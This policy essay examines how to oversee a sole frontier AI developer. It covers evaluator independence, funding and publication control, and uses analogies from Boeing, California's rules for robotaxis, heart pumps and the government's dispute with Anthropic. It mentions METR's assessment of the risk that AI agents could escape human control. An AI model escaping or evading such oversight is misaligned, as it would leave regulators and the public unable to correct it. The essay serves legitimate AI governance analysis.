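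Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, it is too small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

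*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar case against the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Many of the organisations share board members, donors and former employers. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs an organisation called Guidelight. But Hedley also helped lead a public campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, so having worked for a firm does not reliably predict a favourable report on it.

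The main reply to these critics is that few people can do the work. Many of those who understand frontier models have worked at or alongside AI companies, and a complete outsider might be easier to fool. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to have expertise as well as independence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

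The reply has some merit, but it does not justify letting the developer choose its evaluator. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick from it, allowing the developer to object only over security or a conflict of interest. Even with only two evaluators on the list, neither would have to worry that the developer would hire the other next time.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. With a sole developer, this would temporarily exclude the firm's former employees, who may be the only outsiders who know the technology well. One compromise is to let people who recently left the firm explain the system to the evaluation team but not lead the team or sign its conclusions.

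The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it is too lenient about family and friends. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who used to work for an AI company, gave their shares to a sister who still works there, and receives a lucrative job offer from her during the evaluation. A ban on job talks during the evaluation and for a year afterwards would rule out such an offer and exclude hardly anyone from evaluating.

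### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic's announcement described pooled or government funding as better, but neither exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI.

The two companies do a lot of other business together. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude and the two companies would sell services together.

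More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement. They ask that no AI company own or govern its embedded evaluators. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, so it would not meet these conditions.

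Accenture would, however, easily pass a test based on the share of its revenue that comes from the client. The international ethics code for accountants treats a client that provides more than 15% of an auditor's fees for two years running as a threat to independence. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of that revenue each year. A small specialist whose only paying client was a sole developer would be far above the 15% threshold.

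A cap on revenue share would favour large consultancies, which are also the most likely to sell other services related to the developer's product. A better rule would count all revenue that depends on the developer, including joint services, and would apply separately to the unit that does the evaluation. However, Anthropic also depends on Accenture, a large customer it would not want to lose. Accenture also has its own reasons to want Claude to be safe, since it recommends the model to clients.

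METR depends much less on Anthropic for money. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies, although it uses free credits for their models. In August, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could keep paying its staff if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The concern is realistic. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a major donor to AI safety groups and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor's stake creates a weaker conflict than payment for the evaluation, because the donor would have to try to influence a particular report, or the evaluator would have to guess what the donor wanted. But disclosure takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to require it.

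Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. When only one firm has the capability, the rule should also cover equity in its closest rivals, because they would benefit from a damaging report and from learning how the technology works. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

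### Who can end the work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. METR writes that the companies had no right to approve the report, which it considered a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. If companies withdraw when the findings look bad, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

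METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced both the right to withdraw and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A regulator facing a sole developer would badly want other developers to compare it with. METR had four to compare, but its need for access discouraged it from making full use of them.

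The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to this report as an early example of AEF-1 in use, so the standard apparently did not rule out silent withdrawal. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access. The letter's signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Guaranteed access would help METR more, since it already has money but cannot do this work from outside the firm.

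When a company listed in the United States dismisses its auditor, it must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Similarly, an AI developer and its evaluator could announce each evaluation when it begins, and both could explain why if it ends early.

An evaluator needs stronger protection from dismissal when only one firm has the capability, because the evaluator can't take its expertise to a competing developer. It could have a fixed term, such as two years, which the developer could end early only if the regulator agreed that the evaluator had leaked secrets or broken its contract.

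Rotation should apply to individual evaluators more than to their organisations. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Frontier AI has so few qualified evaluators that replacing the whole organisation every few years could mean replacing a good one with a bad one.

### What went wrong at Boeing

Aviation shows what can happen when the people checking a product work for its maker. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated some of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, who know the designs better than its own staff. The FAA used to appoint many of these employees individually, and they reported to it directly. In 2005, it created a system that let manufacturers choose and manage these employees themselves. While Boeing was developing the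 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Two aircraft crashed after faulty readings triggered it, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

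Delegation was not the only cause, but it made Boeing's mistakes easier to miss. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment, and the US transport department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know of the change. A House committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot judged would be catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

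In an internal survey of these employees in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure from Boeing, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person who joins such a unit at a maker of large aircraft, and assign its own safety advisers to the unit's members. Managers who interfere with the members' work can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which must check their assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features.

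Congress therefore took back some control over the choice of evaluators, but Boeing still paid their salaries. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. However, managers could still punish unit members through their pay or layoff ranking.

METR's employees at Anthropic are better protected in this respect, because METR pays them and decides on their promotions. But Boeing's unit members had legal authority from a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic decides whether to release a model even if METR's employees disagree.

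As the FAA handed Boeing more of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, fewer of the agency's own engineers saw how the pieces of the design fitted together. A government that relied entirely on embedded evaluators could likewise lose the expertise to recognise a poor evaluation, so it should do some tests itself, especially of features that are new or changed late in development.

### Who controls publication

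Anthropic's control over METR's reports has changed with each agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that predated the October announcement. Those terms allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but it did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved one of their methods, but they did not change their conclusions.

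Two METR reviews from November list a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information, but no veto. In exchange, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic can't have welcomed that finding, and METR published it anyway, which is some evidence against Gyges's view that METR can't act as a check.

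METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

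Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could make everyone less safe. But withholding that information also protects its commercial lead. When only one firm has a capability, almost any detail about how it works could help a rival, so this exception could cover most of what an evaluator learns.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. Much of it had several plausible explanations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether AI could escape human control is too young for people to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what they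 should contain, but AI companies rarely make claims about risk that are specific enough to verify.

The signatories of the September letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit would help, since details that are commercially valuable this year may not be next year. The list of exceptions would probably change little, because a developer could describe most of Anthropic's redactions as protecting intellectual property or public safety. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board.

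Having someone other than the developer judge each redaction would be more useful. A regulator with the full report could decide whether each redacted passage met an agreed exception, and the published version could state the reason for each cut and when the cut would expire. The regulator would have to protect the secrets, but it could require only the disputed passages if the developer objected to sharing the full report.

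A second evaluator could also read the redacted evidence. The letter's signatories ask companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. If METR and a government institute each assessed the same evidence before seeing the other's conclusion, the public would learn how much the conclusions depended on the evaluator.

### Ways to fund an evaluator

The table compares four funding models by who makes each decision. The entries describe the usual form of each model, though a law or contract could change any of them.

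| Source of funding | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company payment | The developer | The developer | The developer, by ending the contract or access | The evaluator and developer, under their contract |
| Pooled levy | The body that runs the pool | All developers covered by the levy | The body, if developers have a legal duty to give access | The body, under published rules |
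| Government testers | A government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency or ministers, and the developer if access is voluntary | The government, which may classify the results |
| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer, or the developer if it can switch insurers or go without | Usually the insurer and developer, in private |

A pooled levy works best with several developers, because none of them provides most of the money. A sole developer would pay the whole levy, so the law would have to fix the amount for several years and forbid the developer from withholding it. The government could also charge companies that are close to acquiring the capability, or large businesses that use it. The evaluator would still know who funded it, but it would have no reason to fear that a critical report would reduce its income.

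Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. Fees from those companies and from brokers fund most of the board's work. The board does not choose or pay a company's auditor, so its model addresses only poor work by auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that the government approve the new body's standards and that the body be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The body could also organise the re-checks that seem to have helped in Gujarat.

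Government testers have no commercial stake in the result, but they may still depend on the developer's consent, as AISI does. They can also become too deferential to the developer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found that the New York Fed's staff had deferred too much to the banks, even though the banks neither chose nor paid them.

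Insurers have a financial reason to want an accurate evaluation, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They have already funded useful research on driverless cars, including the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes. But an insurer cares only about the losses it has to cover. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million of it, so it has little reason to spend more than that on evaluation. It would also have no claims from similar companies to help set a price. The AI insurance business also has ties to the evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman.

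The closest existing model for embedded evaluators may be the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, whom Bak-Coleman names as an inspiration for the letter. The commission chooses the inspectors, posts at least two to each nuclear plant and generally reassigns them within seven years. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they cannot dismiss an inspector or veto a report. This arrangement would suit a sole developer because it doesn't require a second firm.

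The United States would need a new law to do the same for AI. Until then, Anthropic could voluntarily do part of this by paying several years of evaluation fees in advance to an independent trust. The trust would choose the evaluators and keep the money if Anthropic ended their access early.

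## Granting permission in stages and withdrawing it from a sole supplier

An evaluation protects the public only if a regulator can act on it by refusing, limiting or withdrawing permission. All three are harder when nobody else can supply the product. California rewrote its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, and the new rules let the DMV limit a company's service without shutting it down.

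### Three permits

A company in California first gets a permit to test its cars with a trained driver at the wheel. A second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and a third, the deployment permit, lets the company serve the public. The old rules set no mileage for moving from one permit to the next. The new minimums depend on the vehicle:

| Miles the company must drive | Ordinary cars | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
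|---|---|---|---|
| With a driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Before extending a deployment permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test throughout the operational design domain it is applying for. A company that wants to carry passengers on freeways at night must include those conditions in its testing.

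A company must apply to extend its permit before making any of seven changes, including adding a new area or type of road, using a new vehicle model, and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The 25,000 extra miles required for ordinary cars are a light requirement, because a safety driver can be present throughout and a hundred cars averaging 50 miles per hour could cover the distance in five hours.

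A company can replace the driving software in every car without asking the DMV, unless the new software brings one of the seven listed changes. Requiring approval for each update would delay safety fixes, but the DMV could reasonably ask for notice of major updates.

Few companies have reached the third stage. The California State Assembly counts three that have received driverless deployment permits and one that has received a permit for a car that still needs a human driver. Its figures for current holders are inconsistent, probably because they mix past permits with present ones and driverless cars with other kinds. Nuro, Cruise and Waymo received the three driverless permits, and Cruise later lost its permit. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* shows that in March 2024 Nuro still had a permit covering parts of two counties, and Mercedes-Benz had one for daytime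 freeway driving at up to 40 miles per hour. Other companies may therefore have held permits in June 2026, but Waymo was apparently the only one using its permit to run a large driverless taxi service.

### What a safety case can hide

Companies must also give the DMV a "comprehensive description" of their safety case. It must cover what happens when a part fails and what happens when every part works as designed but the car still misjudges the road. It must also cover cybersecurity, the risks of machine learning, and daily operations.

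California's DMV asks a company to explain how the evidence supports its argument, but doesn't require all the evidence. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence could be highly technical and voluminous. It adds that no single safety standard covers autonomous vehicles, so each company states which standards and methods it used. Officials can request more information and consult outside experts. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the company's cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

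A safety case can fail badly, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and when it handed the work over, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway, with support from its independent adviser, QinetiQ. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

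The DMV could guard against the same mistake by choosing a few claims from each safety case and asking for all the evidence behind them. It could also pay an outside expert to argue that the car is unsafe, since someone with that job has less reason to assume that a long, orderly document is right.

### What the new reports leave out

Once a company is carrying the public, it must send the DMV quarterly reports on the miles each car drove, any cars that were immobilised and any system failures. If there were no immobilised cars or failures, it must say so, so a company can't hide a bad quarter by filing nothing. It must also keep for three years the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision.

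The definitions leave gaps, however. A car counts as immobilised only if it can't continue and a person has to retrieve or drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips. So many of those stops might not count as immobilisations, even if the cars were blocking traffic.

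The DMV also dropped its old reports on "disengagements", which covered every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. The agency had concluded that these reports mixed real failures with routine precautions. The new reports cover malfunctions that lead a person to take over the driving, so they will contain little information about cars with nobody at the wheel.

A driverless car that enters a closed lane has not crashed, stalled or obviously malfunctioned, so it might not appear in any of these reports. The DMV can still find out through the police, who since July 2026 have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also demand information about an incident it learns of from another agency or a public website. But it would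 be simpler to add entries into closed roads to the quarterly reports, since this fault led to California's first major test of its new powers.

### Why the DMV rarely acted

From 2018 until April 2026, California's DMV could punish a self-driving car company only by suspending or revoking its permit. According to the California State Assembly, it acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai was still testing, so its suspension did not interrupt any passenger service. When Cruise lost its permits, Waymo was still operating in San Francisco. Neither case shows what the DMV would do if suspending a company would leave the public with no service at all.

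A regulator might hesitate to suspend a sole supplier because the public would lose the whole service. Suppose a driverless taxi service is worth $100 million a year to the public, including $10 million from freeway trips, and the cars have a fault on freeways that does $30 million of harm. Suspending the whole service would cost the public $100 million to prevent $30 million of harm, so a sensible regulator would leave it running. Barring the cars from freeways would prevent the same harm at a cost of only $10 million, so it would be worth doing.

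If the regulator can only suspend the whole service, the company can also work out that it won't be punished for any fault that does less than $100 million of harm. If a second company were ready to take its passengers, suspension would harm the public much less, so the threat would be more believable.

The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, types of road or hours, or require a person in the car. In its April announcement, the DMV also mentioned limits on speed and on driving in certain weather.

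The best limit depends on the fault. If cars stall at random, halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of stalls. But it doesn't make each remaining car safer, so it is a poor remedy when cars don't recognise roadworks. Keeping the cars away from roadworks removes that danger completely. Lowering the top speed from 65 to 45 miles per hour cuts a car's kinetic energy by about half, which suits faults that are rare but cause serious injuries.

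### The bar on freeway driving

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company stopped its freeway rides nationwide and, in June, filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway service in late July, saying it had updated the software.

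California kept approving other parts of Waymo's expansion. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis alongside the DMV, approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV had already approved the area and the vehicle.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

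The DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving on 11 November, six days after the first incident. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding that the repeated entries into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered deployment and driverless testing, but Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV did not announce the order until 17 November.

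Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

This was a good use of a partial limit. The DMV acted before anybody was hurt, and most of Waymo's passengers could still travel. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the whole permit and asking Waymo to cooperate. Waymo's published safety figures leave out freeways, so its strong record on city streets was not a reason to wait.

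The May response is less reassuring because the DMV says the November incidents happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective action, so the first fix either didn't work or didn't cover enough situations. To get the new restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV has not given a timetable or publicly said how much evidence would be enough.

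The DMV could set the number of closures that Waymo's cars must encounter without a failure. If it wanted 95% confidence that the cars would enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, that number would be about 3,000, by the same reasoning that applies to crash-free miles. Waymo's specialists could supervise these encounters, but the DMV should count a failure every time one had to take over to keep the car out of a closure.

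The state's transport department, Caltrans, keeps its own records of planned lane closures, so the DMV also doesn't have to rely on Waymo for the list. Officials could compare these records with the routes Waymo's cars took and choose which encounters to examine.

Waymo can challenge the order. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its employees conducts the hearing, so a company with a real grievance may not trust the result.

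### Setting triggers in advance

California's rules on restricting and suspending permits do not specify how many incidents should lead to action. This gives the DMV flexibility but also lets a company argue that each new incident is isolated. A sole supplier can make this argument more easily because officials can't point to a rival with fewer incidents.

Before lifting the freeway bar, the DMV could agree with Waymo on a number of incidents per quarter that would trigger an automatic limit. Suppose the DMV considered an average of one minor incident per quarter tolerable. If incidents happen independently, a fleet at that level would have four or more in a quarter only about 2% of the time, while a fleet five times as dangerous would do so about 73% of the time. Four incidents would therefore be a reasonable trigger, with few false alarms.

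Three cars entering the same closure should probably count as one incident, because they shared a cause. For more serious events, such as a car driving at a construction worker, a single case should be enough to meet the trigger. Triggers should rely on police or roadworks records where possible, because the company could avoid a trigger based on its own reports by reporting fewer incidents.

The trigger could impose a limited restriction for 30 days, leaving the final outcome open while officials investigate and the company has a chance to show that the incidents had an innocent explanation. Because the restriction would begin automatically, officials would no longer need the nerve to impose it themselves.

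### When withdrawal could kill people

A robotaxi passenger can take another taxi, but some patients with severe heart failure depend on a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that helps the heart move blood. Until 2021, US surgeons mainly used two models, Medtronic's HVAD and Abbott's HeartMate 3.

Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD, its implanted heart pump, on 3 June 2021. Studies comparing heart pumps had found more strokes and deaths among HVAD patients, and the HVAD sometimes failed to restart after stopping. Medtronic also said that other devices were available, and Abbott said it could meet the extra demand. The FDA told doctors to stop implanting the HVAD. But about 4,000 people already had one, and the FDA did not recommend removing working pumps as a precaution, because the surgery is dangerous.

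Patients therefore benefited from having a second supplier, which both provided the comparison that exposed the HVAD's problems and made it possible to withdraw the device. After the HVAD's withdrawal, HeartMate 3 had no current rival to compare it with or to replace it if it also had to be withdrawn.

For US adults who needed long-term support for the left side of the heart, the HeartMate 3 pump had almost no competition. The 2023 annual report from Intermacs, the national registry for these devices, counted 2,517 people who received their first such pump in 2022, and all but five got one of HeartMate 3's type. Other mechanical heart devices were available, including an artificial heart that replaces both ventricles and a pump for children. By 2025, a possible rival, the BrioVAD, was in a US trial against HeartMate 3.

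In 2024, Abbott recalled the HeartMate 3 and the older HeartMate II. Material could build up around the tube that carries blood out of the pump and slowly squeeze it shut, usually after two years or more. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, citing 273 injuries and 14 deaths. It covered nearly 14,000 devices in the United States.

The FDA described this recall as a correction, and the pump stayed on the market. Abbott told doctors to watch for persistent low-flow alarms and explained how to diagnose a blockage. Surgeons continued to implant the pump.

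The FDA was almost certainly right to keep it available. About 86% of patients survive for a year with a pump of this type. In a trial that ended in 2001, only about 25% of similar patients survived that long on drugs alone. Treatment has improved since then, but even if half would now survive a year without a pump, denying it to 2,500 people would lead to about 900 extra deaths within a year. The 14 reported deaths occurred over many years, and although others may have gone unreported, the true number is very unlikely to approach 900 a year.

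This calculation also shows why the FDA could not credibly threaten to withdraw HeartMate 3 unless it had a catastrophic fault. The FDA could still demand a redesign, warnings, patient monitoring and faster reporting. Such powers matter most when there is only one supplier, because they are the only ones the supplier expects the regulator to use.

### A registry the maker does not own

The FDA also had Intermacs, a source of evidence that Abbott did not own. Intermacs began collecting data in 2006 with support from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the FDA and Medicare. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, a professional body, took it over in 2018.

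Hospitals record each patient's condition before surgery and the type of pump. They then report the patient's progress at set intervals, along with deaths, strokes, infections, bleeding and pump failures. Because every patient has a start date, researchers can calculate how the risk changes over time. They can't do this from complaints sent to the manufacturer unless they also know how many patients had the pump and for how long.

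Doctors have used hospital records to find a problem with one of these pumps before. In 2014, doctors at three hospitals reported a sharp rise in blood clots in the HeartMate II. The share of patients with a confirmed clot within three months of surgery had risen from 2.2% before March 2011 to 8.4% by the start of 2013. Researchers using Intermacs data found a similar increase nationally. Both groups could detect the rise without a rival pump by comparing new patients with earlier ones.

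This works better for a heart pump than for software, because a pump's design changes slowly. Even so, hospitals may overlook or misclassify a complication, and the Intermacs registry's forms may not have a separate entry for a new kind of fault. Surgeons' journal articles had described outside pressure on the pump's outflow tube several years before the 2024 recall. The pump's maker also pays for some studies that use the registry, although it does not enter the patients' data.

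A similar registry for frontier AI could collect reports from the companies and agencies that use a model, covering the version, the task, how often they used it and what went wrong. It would probably miss more failures than a hospital registry, because a company may not notice that a model gave it bad advice, while a hospital knows whether a patient has died. It would still give a regulator some evidence that the developer had not selected.

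### Planning for the loss of a supplier

The HVAD's withdrawal went fairly smoothly because Abbott could supply HeartMate 3 pumps instead. If Abbott had to stop selling them, hospitals would have no comparable alternative. US law generally requires makers of important drugs to give the FDA six months' notice before they stop production, where possible. The equivalent duty for device makers is tied to public health emergencies, so they can often withdraw a device with little warning.

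A regulator could make notice a condition of permission, and could also require a sole supplier to keep spare parts and trained staff for existing users even if the supplier stopped taking new ones. Medtronic had to do much the same for its HVAD heart pump, and safety notices about the pump's parts continued after sales ended. For software, an independent body could hold a secure copy and the instructions for running it, though a copy of a dangerous AI model would need strong protection.

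Buyers can do more than regulators to create a second supplier. In the 1970s, the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters depended on one engine model from Pratt & Whitney, which often stalled. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984, it gave General Electric three-quarters of the next year's order, and Pratt & Whitney offered better terms and a more reliable engine. Paying for two designs was expensive, but the Air Force no longer had to accept one company's terms.

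### The government as customer

In its dealings with Anthropic, the US government was a buyer that also had the power to restrict the product. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, and Claude was reportedly the first frontier model on its classified networks. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked much of this in March.

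The president had nonetheless given the Pentagon six months to switch to other suppliers. The government was calling Anthropic a risk while admitting it couldn't immediately do without Claude. Those six months had not ended when the Commerce Department applied its export controls to Mythos and Fable on 12 June.

These controls were much less targeted than California's freeway ban. They covered the more restricted Fable as well as Mythos. A partial limit might have turned off the affected abilities or restricted them to vetted users, while leaving the other abilities available to everyone. Officials took roughly this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The government also didn't publish its criteria for imposing or lifting the controls. Fable returned, and a newer version was on public sale by September, but other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid the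 same treatment.

The withdrawal may also have hurt the government less than it hurt other customers, because export controls don't normally prevent an American agency from using an American product. An agency that can keep a model while taking it away from everyone else has less reason to look for a narrower solution.

A regulator that depends on the product can still judge some things well, because it sees how the product performs in daily use and has a strong interest in finding faults that could hurt its own work. But it may excuse a fault because it needs the product, or exaggerate one to gain an advantage in a contract dispute. The Anthropic case raises more suspicion of exaggerating faults than of excusing them.

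The June order on frontier models creates a similar conflict. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models the government reviews, and the NSA has an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. The director's expertise is a good reason to ask for advice, but someone else should make the final decision.

Governments have previously separated safety regulation from the promotion or use of a technology. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Nimrod review, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the safety of military aircraft independently of the people who buy and fly them. The authority is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so the separation is incomplete, but officials who need an aircraft for an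 operation no longer decide alone whether it is safe.

The United States could do something similar without creating a new agency. CAISI could judge a model's safety. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could give CAISI evidence from their own use and state publicly that they are customers. If they wanted to keep using a model that CAISI had restricted, they could ask for a written exemption with an end date. Congress would need to protect CAISI's staff and budget from the Commerce Department's political leaders, since that department applied the controls in June.
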